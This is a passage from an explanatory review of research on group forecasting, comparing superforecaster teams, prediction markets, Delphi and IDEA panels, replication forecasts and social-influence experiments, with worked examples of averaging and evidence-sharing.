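The choice of forecasters affected accuracy more than the choice between teams and markets. In the same fourth-season data, superforecasters improved the score by about 0.045, or 21 percent, even though the ordinary crowds were more than three times as large. A plain average of the superforecaster teams' forecasts was more accurate than the ordinary teams' forecasts, even when the ordinary teams' forecasts had every statistical refinement applied.

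The superforecasters in the market traded independently and had no team to talk to, yet their market price scored 0.173, clearly better than the 0.203 of about 430 ordinary people working in teams. Much of the accuracy that people credit to superforecaster teams therefore came from the individual superforecasters.

The teams' contribution beyond that talent is harder to determine because the superforecasters were not randomly assigned to teams or the market. Of 107 who had already spent a season in elite teams, 85 chose to stay in them, while most of the elite traders had earned their status by trading. Atanasov and colleagues also found that the elite and ordinary teams' combined forecasts were about equally well calibrated. The elite teams' advantage was a wider gap between the probabilities they gave to events that happened and those they gave to events that did not.

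In the second year, members of the first elite teams averaged a score of 0.07 in the last week of a question, less than half the error of trained ordinary teams (see the table above). They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members. According to *Superforecasters*, a summary of the research by the Association for Psychological Science, they were also more likely than other participants to share news and ask their teammates questions.

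In *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015), Mellers and colleagues report that superforecasters kept their accuracy for two years running. If luck had produced their first-year results, their scores should have slipped back towards the average in the second. Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created.

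Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, found a way to test the "created" part. Good Judgment invited roughly the top 2 percent of each condition to join an elite team. People just above the cutoff had almost the same first-year record as people just below it, and luck largely determined who fell on which side. Any jump in second-year accuracy at the cutoff should therefore come from the invitation and what followed, not from talent. (Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.)

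They found a jump of 0.265 standard deviations (standard error 0.035). They counted everyone invited, including those who declined, so that keener people accepting more often could not inflate the estimate. If anything, this understates the effect on those who joined.

The estimated effect of joining an elite team is convincing, but joining changed several things at once. Members got excellent teammates, training in probability and a flattering title, and they may have tried harder to live up to it. The people just below the cutoff stayed where they were, some in ordinary teams and some alone, so the jump in accuracy at the cutoff doesn't isolate the effect of moving from solitary work to teamwork. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether elite teams did better because members had more information or because they analysed it better. The outcome is again individual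 accuracy, and averaging the same people's separate forecasts might have produced part of the gain.

### Which teams did well

Horowitz and colleagues pooled the second and third years and found that ordinary teams were only slightly more accurate than people working alone, while elite teams were far more accurate than both. This result is less favorable to ordinary teams than the second-year scores in the table, and it suggests that putting people in a team does not guarantee much improvement.

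Researchers studied the explanations that team members posted with their forecasts to find out what distinguished the better teams. Trained teams, and especially elite teams, posted more explanations per question. Members of elite teams also wrote longer first explanations and were more likely to add to them later.

Members shared the discussion more evenly in elite teams than in other teams. In a typical elite discussion, the most active member posted three to six times as often as the average member. In the other teams, the most active member posted at least eight times as often as the average on about half of the questions, so many of these discussions were closer to one person's notes than to an exchange. Teams in which more members replied were more accurate, even after Horowitz and colleagues controlled for training and elite status. The benefit levelled off once about 40 percent of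 a team had joined in.

They also sorted the explanations into 45 topics with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together. In one topic, members acknowledged and followed their teammates. Two others involved analysis, such as citing sources or reasoning about probabilities. In one analytical post, a member used past price swings to put the chance of a price reaching 105 at about 14 percent, noted that option prices implied about 10 percent, and asked teammates to criticise the calculation.

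In the elite teams, explanations that combined the teamwork topic with analysis were associated with more accurate forecasts, but following teammates without adding analysis was not. This fits the idea that deliberation helps when people check and extend each other's reasoning, and does little when they only defer. The statistical support is thin, because one of the two combinations was significant only at the 10 percent level and the pattern appeared in no other teams. The association may also exist simply because good forecasters write better explanations.

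### A tournament in which few people changed their minds

Good Judgment's participants learned their scores as questions closed, usually within months, and could see which teammates had been right. Feedback was much slower for the subjects discussed in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 superforecasters and specialists held long discussions and forecast threats from artificial intelligence, nuclear war, engineered diseases and other sources, some as far ahead as 2100.

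*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament in which participants went through four stages of deliberation. The organisers rewarded accurate predictions and rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. If exchanging reasons were enough to make informed people agree, these participants should have agreed.

The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. For a global catastrophe, the figures were 20 and 9 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The institute reports in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise found that neither group had materially changed the other's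 views after four months.

Several participants offered explanations in the comments under the announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single opening forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded from memory. This participant described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" and thought a team of three to five might have been more engaging. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered if strong team identities had made people stubborn. These are only a few people's recollections, but Good Judgment's best teams, which posted constantly and updated often, seem to have overcome the practical obstacles they describe.

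Lasting disagreement is not the same as failure. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, and a group that converged might have converged on the wrong answer. Some of the short-range questions have resolved, however. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172, and it describes the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

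Overall, the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, but they made different mistakes. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3 percent and the specialists 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and the specialists 24.6 percent. The superforecasters came closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Each group would have been more accurate on some questions if it had moved its forecasts towards the other's.

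The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. The size of that gain is less surprising because the participants still disagreed, and averaging helps most when forecasts differ. But the median was no more accurate than a simple formula that extended current trends. The scores also did little to resolve the original dispute, because participants' accuracy on the short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with how dangerous they thought the rest of the century would be.

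## First and second estimates compared: Delphi, IDEA and small groups

Delphi and IDEA panels begin with private estimates, unlike Good Judgment's teams. Researchers can therefore score the same panelists on the same questions before and after they exchange views, and have done so since at least 1970.

### Delphi's record

Rowe and Wright collected studies that compared a Delphi panel's final answer with the average of its first-round answers, or with the average answer of people who never interacted. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with no substantial difference in another two.

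The 12 favourable studies vary a lot in strength. Only five reported a significant improvement, and two of those five may describe the same data. In another five, Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin too small to rule out chance. In the last two, it helped only under some conditions. Jolson and Rossow found that panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions about their own fields, and less accurate on other questions. Parenté and colleagues found that panels got better at predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would. This is discouraging for tournament forecasting, where most questions are about whether an event will happen.

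In the two unfavourable studies, Gustafson and colleagues found that the final answers were worse than the first-round averages on seven of eight items, and Boje and Murnighan found that their panels got worse on three of four. Sniezek's study was one of the ties because the panellists had all been given the same information and therefore had nothing to tell each other.

A count like this doesn't show how large the gain was, and it leaves out studies with published results for only the final round. The student panellists often answered almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter. People who know nothing about a subject have little reason to stick to their first guess, so they drift towards the average of other uninformed guesses, which may not improve the panel's answer. Experiments of this kind could understate how much Delphi helps experts.

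Delphi was more accurate than ordinary unstructured groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. In a further study, by Brockhoff, it did better on almanac questions but worse on forecasts. Rowe and Wright conclude that Delphi is substantially more accurate than traditional groups but only somewhat more accurate than a plain average of independent estimates. An organisation therefore has more reason to use Delphi in place of a meeting than in place of averaging forecasts collected by email.

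### Answering a second time

Two of the Delphi studies, one by Boje and Murnighan and one by Parenté and colleagues, included control groups that answered again without feedback. Those groups did at least as well as the panels that received feedback.

This weakens the 12-to-2 count. Parenté and colleagues' study is one of the 12 because accuracy on the "when" questions rose over the rounds, but feedback may not have contributed to the rise. Some of the other favourable studies might have found the same if they had included a group that received no feedback.

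Rowe and Wright blame the simplified feedback, since a mean or median alone gives panellists a reason to conform but no new information. Boje and Murnighan did pass on some written arguments, but Rowe and Wright think no kind of feedback would have helped with that task and those participants. In Rowe and Wright's own 1996 experiment, some participants answered again without feedback, others saw averages, and others saw reasons. Those who saw reasons improved most. This is controlled evidence that exchanging reasons can improve estimates more than answering again alone, but most of the older experiments did not use this version of Delphi.

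### Averaging and discussion on the Great Barrier Reef

IDEA should be a fairer test because its panellists see both numbers and reasons. Hemming and colleagues published separate figures for averaging and for the second round in their reef study. They could score only 13 of the 14 quantities because the method of recording turtle strandings changed during the survey.

They first rescaled the answers to each question so that the lowest best estimate anyone gave became 0 and the highest became 1. With *b* for the rescaled estimate and *x* for the rescaled true value, the error on a question is

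$$\left|\log_{10}\frac{x+1}{b+1}\right|$$

A perfect estimate has an error of 0, and the worst possible error is about 0.30. The table gives the average error over all questions.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Median group (5 to 9 people) | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| All 58 people averaged together | 0.030 | 0.029 |

Averaging a group's first estimates reduced the typical error by 0.010, and the second round reduced it by another 0.005, so about two thirds of the total improvement came from averaging. (Elsewhere the paper gives the groups' first-round error as 0.031, which would make the second reduction 0.004.) After ten days of discussion, the median individual was still less accurate than the median group had been before the discussion.

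The result in the bottom row is even less encouraging. When Hemming and colleagues averaged the estimates of all 58 people who completed both rounds, the error was only 0.001 lower in the second round than in the first. These people had talked in eight separate groups, and a single discussion among all of them might have had a different effect. But someone who already had 58 independent estimates would have gained very little from these discussions.

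Discussion improved the intervals more. In the first round, the 80 percent intervals of both individuals and groups contained the true value 69 percent of the time, so averaging had not improved calibration. In the second round, the median group's intervals contained it 77 percent of the time, a gain of one question out of 13, without becoming wider. The intervals averaged over all 58 people still contained it 69 percent of the time.

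Participants were reluctant to change their best estimates. They did so on a median of three questions, and about two thirds of those changes were improvements. When a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth only 52 percent of the time, so the groups' lower error must have come from a minority of large corrections.

These numbers are harder to interpret because the error measure depends on the range of answers, so one extreme answer makes everyone else's errors look smaller. On the starfish question, the true value was 0.14 per tow and one participant's first answer was 60. If the answers ran from 0 to 60, an estimate of 4, nearly thirty times the true value, would have an error of only about 0.027, the same as the median group's average error in the second round. Hemming and colleagues also compared the changes with practical thresholds, such as the density at which a starfish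 outbreak begins. On 10 of the 13 questions, the median improvement among individuals who improved exceeded the threshold, so many of the corrections were large enough to matter to a reef manager.

### People who left and questions that changed

Dropouts cannot explain the gain in the reef study, because both rounds' averages exclude them. The people who withdrew had been about as accurate in the first round as those who stayed, and most said they had too many other commitments. This answers, for one study, Rowe and Wright's open question of whether dropouts are the worst forecasters or just the busiest.

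Keeping the first estimates of people who left would have made the final group averages worse by 0.002, nearly half of the second round's improvement. An organiser who loses a quarter of a panel therefore has to choose between continuing with a smaller group and keeping the missing members' first estimates at some loss of accuracy.

Clearer wording is a more serious rival explanation. The facilitator rewrote the two ambiguous reef questions between rounds. On the starfish question, two participants' estimates moved closer to the truth by more than 20 starfish per tow, and Hemming and colleagues say improvements this large usually came from clearing up misunderstood wording. The improvements were real, and the first-round charts helped by showing people that they might have misread a question. But an organiser could get much of the same benefit by testing the questions on a few people, fixing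 them, and then asking everyone else once.

Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group, so the improvement may have come from the feedback and discussion or simply from asking people to revise. Two control groups would have helped, one revising after a pause and the other after receiving only the corrected wording.

### Geopolitical and engineering forecasts

IDEA's developers also entered it in the IARPA tournament that Good Judgment won. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, report that it performed well relative to an equally weighted average and a prediction market. They caution that some results were not statistically significant and the study may have been too small to detect important effects. They value discussion partly because it shares knowledge and partly because it removes ambiguity,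 so the wording problem arises here too.

Hanea, Burgman and colleagues later analysed four years of these forecasts in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. The data covered 155 questions and 150 people, in groups of about ten, who had each answered at least one question in both rounds. A typical question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. They plotted each person's average Brier score before discussion against their average afterwards. Most people who changed their forecasts improved. Because each person was compared with themselves, dropouts cannot have produced this result.

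These are individual scores, so averaging might have provided some of the same gain. *Compromising improves forecasting* (Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami, 2023) cites an estimate by Satopää and colleagues that, when forecasters can discuss their predictions, about a quarter of the improvement comes from better information, a quarter from less bias and half from less noise, meaning random error. Averaging independent forecasts also cancels random error, so it could provide up to half of what individuals gain from discussion.

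Ferreiro and colleagues averaged the forecasts within 88 Good Judgment teams. The averages had lower Brier scores than the members' individual forecasts in every period they examined, from about 100 days before a question's deadline onwards. The team members had already been talking to each other, so averaging is still worthwhile after discussion. The analysis has no forecasts from before the discussion for comparison.

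Discussion could also make averaging less effective by making people wrong in the same direction. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* examines this in geopolitical forecasts and concludes that the loss of independence was fairly small and that better group accuracy made up for it. This finding is more relevant than the individual scores because it concerns the aggregate. But Hanea, Burgman and colleagues say they had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so they cannot rule out that repetition caused the changes.

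People who posted more comments and shared or viewed more articles had better Brier scores. Keenness could explain both their activity and their accuracy, as it could for Good Judgment's commenters. People also became more confident after discussion, giving narrower ranges around their probabilities. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy and unrelated to how active they had been. The researchers suspect that people narrowed their ranges after seeing everyone else's.

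The need for correction is most obvious in engineering. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability* (Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, 2020) describes a reliability assessment for the Australian Department of Defence that combined IDEA with Cooke's Classical Model. The average expert's 90 percent intervals contained the true value only 36 percent of the time.

Averaging the experts' estimates with equal weights improved calibration, and so did discussion followed by a revised estimate. Weighting the experts by their performance then made the forecasts more precise. The reef results only partly matched this pattern, since averaging improved the best estimates but not the calibration of the intervals. The defence work was a case study of a full procedure, so it is good evidence that the procedure works better than asking one engineer, but much weaker evidence that the discussion caused the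 improvement.

### Groups that talk until they agree

A recent set of experiments had people answer some questions twice without discussing them, a control that the IDEA studies lack. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, put 500 people in Argentina into groups of four. Everyone first answered eight general-knowledge questions alone. Each group then discussed four of them, chosen at random, in an online chatroom, with five minutes per question to try to agree on an answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

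On the same day, the same people also answered four questions twice without discussing them, and their second answers were modestly better. Their answers to the discussed questions improved much more, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. Answering a second time therefore accounted for only a small part of the gain in this experiment.

People had also spent five more minutes on each question they discussed, so the extra thinking might explain the improvement. In another experiment, the researchers taught 160 people to break a problem into smaller estimates, such as estimating the number of steps inside an obelisk by comparing it with a 20-storey building. Half then worked in groups of four, while the other half worked alone and typed their reasoning into an empty chatroom. Both halves improved more on the questions they had worked through than on the others, and people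 in groups improved more than those working alone.

These two comparisons use individual answers, so they mix any benefit from discussion with the benefit of averaging, which people also get when they adopt the group's consensus. In the first experiment, the groups' agreed answers had an average error of 0.72, compared with 1.18 for the mean of the same four people's opening answers (on a scale that makes different questions comparable). The agreed answers therefore had 39 percent less error than averaging alone produced, a far larger reduction than in the reef study. This reduction includes any improvement from considering the question a second time, but the undiscussed questions suggest that this improvement was small.

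The type of question probably explains much of the difference. People can work out the height of a tower from things they already know, and a group that finds a good line of reasoning can correct an estimate that is wrong by a factor of five. This is harder to do for the probability that a president will leave office by June. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to questions with categorical answers.

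In a forecasting study by Dezecache and colleagues (2022), small groups of untrained members of the public discussed predictions and agreed on them. Averaging as few as two groups' agreed predictions gave better results than averaging 100 individual predictions. People's own predictions also became more accurate after the discussion. If this holds up, a few small groups could replace a large crowd. However, the study compared people who had talked with people who had answered alone, so it does not show how much people would have gained from a second attempt without discussion. It also does not show whether the groups would beat a good weighted average, like the kind Good Judgment used.

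### Predicting which findings will replicate

The largest use of IDEA so far has been predicting whether published findings will hold up when another team repeats the study. The repliCATS project (Collaborative Assessments for Trustworthy Science) collected these forecasts for SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Participants gave the probability that a repeat study would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

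Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, report an early test with 25 claims whose replications had already taken place. Five groups of five people judged every claim. Their combined forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent for 84 percent of the claims. The area under the curve was 0.94, which means that if one claim that had replicated and one that had not were picked at random, the first would have the higher probability about 94 percent of the time.

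The test was easy in some ways, so this result may be less impressive than it looks. Most of the claims came from psychology, and most of the participants were psychologists. The replication results were already public, and Fraser and colleagues expected some participants to know them. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, explain that the organisers removed ten claims that had been in the news and told anyone who was sure of an outcome to stay out of the discussion. Staying out would have protected the other members' forecasts, but the average still included the forecast of the person who knew.

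The test also had no comparison group. All five groups discussed all 25 claims, spending about 15 minutes on private reading and 15 on discussion for each. Fraser and colleagues compared their 84 percent with published results for surveys and prediction markets, which ranged from 61 to 86 percent on other sets of studies. Some of the results at the top of that range came from surveys of people who never spoke to each other.

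*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) reports a later, harder test, on 29 claims that researchers tried to replicate only after the forecasts were in. The participants were 88 undergraduates and 98 more experienced people, mostly graduate students and academics. A separate team forecast the same claims with a survey and a prediction market. The table gives the share of forecasts on the right side of 50 percent.

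| Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Experienced groups, first round | 69% |
| Experienced groups, second round | 64% |
| Undergraduate groups, first round | 59% |
| Undergraduate groups, second round | 66% |
| Survey average, no discussion | 72% |
| Final market price | 69% |
| Opening market price, set from the original *p*-values | 76% |

Discussion helped the undergraduates and slightly hurt the experienced groups. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so always predicting success would have been right 66 percent of the time, as often as either kind of group after discussion. The survey, which involved no discussion, did slightly better, and a simple rule based on the original papers' statistics did best. A difference of seven percentage points is only two claims, so the ranking is not reliable, but there is no sign of a large benefit from deliberation.

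The results are similar on the researchers' other measure, 1 minus the absolute distance between forecast and outcome. When the outcome is yes or no, a group's mean forecast scores exactly the same as the average of its members' scores, so this measure cannot show any gain from averaging. A change between rounds therefore reflects movement towards or away from the outcome. The undergraduate groups went from 0.535 to 0.544 and the experienced groups from 0.569 to 0.564, and both changes are too small to matter in practice.

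The undergraduates revised their forecasts by about five percentage points more than the experienced participants did, and more often in the right direction. They may have had more to learn from each other. The experienced participants may also have trusted their own rules of thumb too much, since they ended up no more accurate. No group in the study revised without discussion.

The main SCORE results appeared in 2026 in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, by Mody and 33 co-authors, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*. The forecasts covered 3,000 papers, and 37 strong replications were available to check them. The repliCATS groups classified 68 percent correctly, and a rival project that used paid surveys and prediction markets classified 73 percent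 correctly. The median area under the curve was 0.76 for both. The deliberating groups did about as well as the surveys and markets, but their accuracy was well below the 84 percent of the early test.

This compares two whole systems with different participants and incentives, so it cannot isolate the effect of discussion. Comparing first and second estimates within one system would come closer, and the public dataset *repliCATS-SCORE* now makes this possible. It contains every participant's first and second judgements for 4,000 claims, along with their written reasons and 38 ways of combining the forecasts. Anyone can use it to check whether the second-round average is more accurate than the first on the claims that researchers have tried to replicate. However, all the participants used IDEA, so the dataset has no comparison group that answered twice without discussion.

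## How seeing others' estimates and hearing their reasons changes accuracy

Most of the panels described so far received other people's numbers and reasons together, so their results can't show which of the two affected accuracy. A colleague's reasons may help a forecaster learn a new fact or notice a mistake, whereas the number alone shows which way to move but not why. A group that exchanges reasons can also end up at a forecast nobody held at the start.

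### What numbers alone can do

Suppose three people forecast an event at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, so their mean is 0.667. They see each other's numbers, hear no reasons, and each move halfway to the mean. The new forecasts are 0.583, 0.633 and 0.783, which are closer together but still average 0.667. If the event happens, the average individual Brier score improves from 0.140 to 0.118, while the mean forecast's score stays at 0.111.

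If only the person at 0.5 moves, and goes all the way to 0.667, the mean rises to 0.722. The group's score improves to 0.077 if the event happens. If it doesn't happen, the score worsens from 0.444 to 0.522, because the person who moved had been the most accurate of the three.

More generally, let person *i* move a fraction *k<sub>i</sub>* of the way to the mean, and let *k̄* be the average of these fractions. The new mean is a weighted average of the *n* first forecasts:

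$$\bar p_{\text{new}} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1 - k_i + \bar k}{n}$$

When only the person at 0.5 moves, the weight of that person's first forecast in the group mean falls from a third to 11 percent, and the weights of the other two rise to 44 percent each. Exchanging estimates therefore reweights the first forecasts in favor of people who don't change theirs. All forecasts of a yes-or-no event lie on the same side of the outcome, so the mean improves only if the less accurate members move more. The mean also can't leave the range of the first forecasts.

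Forecasters herd when they move toward a forecast because others hold it, without new evidence. They may do this because they think the others know better, or because they don't want to stand out. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, describes a 1955 experiment in which Deutsch and Gerard separated these motives. People still conformed when they were anonymous, but significantly less than when they could see each other, which supports Delphi's use of anonymity.

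### Less diversity, about the same error

The best-known warning about this pull comes from an experiment in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). It put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and tested their general knowledge, rather than their forecasting, with six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accurate answers. Between answers, they saw the group's mean, all 12 individual estimates, or nothing.

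Many students got the order of magnitude wrong. There were 198 murders, but a few huge guesses raised the mean of the first answers to 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore averaged the logarithms of the estimates, which is equivalent to using the geometric mean, and got 174. They also measured errors on a logarithmic scale.

Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread of the estimates but reduced the group's error only slightly. This gain may have depended on the choice of questions. On all six, the arithmetic mean was above the truth and the geometric mean below it, so showing people the arithmetic mean pulled the geometric mean up towards the truth.

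Lorenz and colleagues also found that the true value ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates, so anyone who used that range to judge the uncertainty would be misled more often. The students became more confident too, although the groups had hardly become more accurate.

"Undermine" is a strong word for these results, since the groups' combined answers did not get worse. If the spread of a set of estimates shrinks and the group's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall. Becker cites a reanalysis by Farrell that found this decrease. The experiment demonstrates the danger that a group will look more certain than it should.

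### Two experiments with better results

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, investigated why Lorenz's groups had not gained more. They asked students at the University of Pennsylvania 16 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the tallest building and the share of American deaths from heart disease. Some students answered twice on their own. The others, in groups of eight to ten, saw a table of everyone's first estimates and confidence ratings, chatted online for 90 seconds, and then answered again in private.

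Students who worked in groups improved significantly on 12 of the 16 questions, while those who worked alone did not improve significantly on any. Paying some groups for the accuracy of their median and others for individual accuracy made no consistent difference.

These are individual scores, however, so moving towards the middle of the group could explain the gain. Gürçay and colleagues' own model makes this explanation plausible. Write *e* for a person's first estimate, *m* for the group's median, *n* for the group's size and *c* for the number of members the person expects to do worse. The model predicts a second estimate of

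$$\frac{c}{n}\,e + \frac{n-c}{n}\,m$$

Under the formula, someone in a group of ten who expects seven others to do worse would keep 70 percent of the weight on their own estimate. The formula leaves out what people wrote in the chat, yet the second estimates it predicted were more accurate than the first ones on 15 of the 16 questions. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from seeing other people's estimates.

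Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested the group's average directly by giving 1,360 people recruited online visual estimation tasks, such as judging the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. Participants answered three times, with one minute for each answer, and earned more for accurate ones. In networks of 40, they saw only the average answer of the people they were connected to. Everyone in the decentralised networks had the same number of connections, while one person in the centralised networks had far more than the others.

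In the 13 decentralised networks, the standard deviation of the answers fell by 43 percent and the average individual error by 23 percent. The error of the groups' mean answer also fell by 10 percent, from 0.69 to 0.62 standard deviations, and the error of their median answer fell by 12 percent. In the centralised networks, the group improved if the central person's first estimate and the truth were on the same side of the group's average, and got worse if they were on opposite sides.

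The mean improved in the decentralised networks because people with larger errors made larger revisions (the correlation was 0.41). The less accurate people probably gave their own answers less weight, since the mean would not have changed on average if everyone had moved by the same fraction. The correlation alone would be weak evidence of this, because people far from the truth are often far from the group as well and have further to move. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, found the same tendency in Lorenz's data. As Becker reports, people whose estimates were closer to the truth changed them less.

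### Why the results differ

The three experiments have different designs, and their main results are not measures of the same thing.

| | Lorenz and colleagues | Gürçay and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Swiss geography and crime | General knowledge | Visual estimates |
| What people saw | The group's mean or all estimates | All estimates, confidence ratings and a chat | The average of their connections |
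| Group size | 12 | 8 to 10 | 40 |
| Main accuracy result | Error of the group's geometric mean | Error of individuals | Error of the group's mean and median |
| Effect of exchange | Little change | Improvement | Improvement if no one was central |

Scoring on a logarithmic scale can change the result. Suppose one person revises their estimate of the number of murders from 2,000 to 1,000, and another from 100 to 50. The first revision reduces the absolute error by 1,000 and the second increases it by 50, so together they look like a large improvement. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes cancel out because both people halved their estimates.

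Gürçay and colleagues reanalysed Lorenz's data using absolute errors and found that social influence had helped. When they applied Lorenz's measure to their own data, their results resembled Lorenz's. But they also report that their findings did not change when they used logarithmic errors with their usual statistical tests, so the scale can't fully explain why their conclusions differed from Lorenz's. Their tests compared each person's first and second answers, whereas Lorenz's main test, they argue, ignored that the same people answered repeatedly, which makes real improvements harder to detect. Becker also argues that Lorenz's experiment was too small to detect a gain as large as the one seen in the decentralised networks.

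Lorenz's groups don't obviously differ in network shape from Becker's successful ones, since everyone in Lorenz's groups saw the same information. But people with equal access can still have unequal influence if some are more stubborn or persuasive. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that centralisation's effect depends on people's initial estimates.

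They model the group's final answer as

$$a(\omega) = \omega\,a_1 + (1-\omega)\,\bar a$$

where *ā* is the mean of the first estimates, *a*<sub>1</sub> is the estimate of one randomly chosen person, and *ω* is that person's extra influence. Suppose the truth is 200, nine people guess 150 and one guesses 10,000. The mean is 1,135. If *ω* is one third and the influential person is one of the nine, the group's answer falls to 807. This is still a bad estimate, but a better one, and there is a 90 percent chance that the influential person will be one of the nine. When the estimates have no such long tail, giving one person extra influence mostly throws away the benefit of averaging.

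Almaatouq and colleagues checked this against four experiments, including Lorenz's and Becker's, with 2,885 participants in total. Concentrated influence reduced the group's error when the first estimates had a long tail, and increased it when they were closer to a normal distribution. The researchers assumed that any social interaction makes influence less equal than in a simple average. This is reasonable, but they didn't measure it directly in every group.

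Probabilities have to lie between 0 and 1, so they can't have the long tail that forecasts of a quantity can have, as with the estimate of 60 starfish per tow on the Great Barrier Reef. If Almaatouq and colleagues' result also holds for probabilities, which they did not test, keeping influence equal would make forecasts more accurate on most tournament questions.

### What reasons add

Suppose three forecasters each start by giving an event a probability of 0.5. Each then learns a different, independent fact that lowers the odds by a third, so each says 0.4. Someone who knew all three facts would put the odds at 8 to 27, a probability of 0.23. Sharing only their estimates would leave the forecasters at 0.4, since they already agree, but sharing their reasons could bring them to 0.23.

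Few experiments besides Rowe and Wright's in 1996 have separated the effect of seeing others' estimates from that of hearing their reasons. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 study by Best, who found that a Delphi group given reasons as well as statistics was more accurate than one given statistics alone. Gustafson and colleagues compared written feedback with spoken discussion in 1973, and according to Becker, only discussion improved on independent estimates. But the people who worked alone answered only once, so some of the benefit could have come from thinking again, and the study may have been too small to detect a benefit from written feedback.

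Discussion can also fail to bring out what people know. Suppose a panel of three must choose between two job candidates, Ada and Bo. Ada has six strengths and Bo has four, all equally important. Every member knows all of Bo's strengths, but knowledge of Ada's is split among the members, two each. Each member prefers Bo by four to two, although Ada would win by six to four if they combined what they knew.

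Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In experiments that Garold Stasser and colleagues began in the 1980s, groups in this position often chose the worse candidate and spent much of their time on facts that everyone already had. This is partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to one member comes up 30 percent of the time, while a fact known to all three comes up 66 percent of the time. Members who all prefer Bo also have little reason to keep looking for arguments in favour of Ada.

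This is a problem for procedures that ask only people with extreme estimates to give their reasons. In the example, nobody's estimate is extreme, so the facilitator would have nobody to question. The example supports Rowe and Wright's suggestion to collect reasons from everyone, even when the first estimates agree.

The most striking result in favour of discussion comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, which Navajas and colleagues published in 2018. They asked 5,180 people at a live event to answer general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then tried to agree on answers in groups of five, and finally answered alone again. Averaging the agreed answers of just four groups was more accurate than averaging all the first individual answers.

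Members of a group could combine their knowledge, but the groups remained independent, so averaging across them could still cancel some of their errors. Participants reported that explaining their arguments was an important part of the discussion. But as Becker points out, Navajas and colleagues did not include groups that exchanged only numbers, so some of the gain could have come from seeing others' estimates. People could also work out the answers to the questions from things they knew, although a later study by Dezecache and colleagues found a similar advantage for small groups making forecasts.

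### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose five people vote on whether an event will happen. Three have read the same article, which is weak evidence against it. The other two each have a separate piece of stronger evidence for it. If the article counts as −1 and each stronger piece as +2, the total is +3 and the group should say "yes". But the vote is three to two for "no", because the article influenced three votes and each stronger piece influenced only one. If the five share everything they know, they all reach +3 and vote "yes".

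Sharing only part of the evidence can have the opposite effect. Suppose each of the five has a different piece of evidence, worth +1, +1, +1, +1 and −3. The total is +1, so "yes" is the best answer given their combined evidence, and they vote for it four to one. If only the person with the −3 shares their evidence, the other four move to −2 and that person stays at −3, so all five vote "no". If everyone shared, all five would be at +1 and vote "yes".

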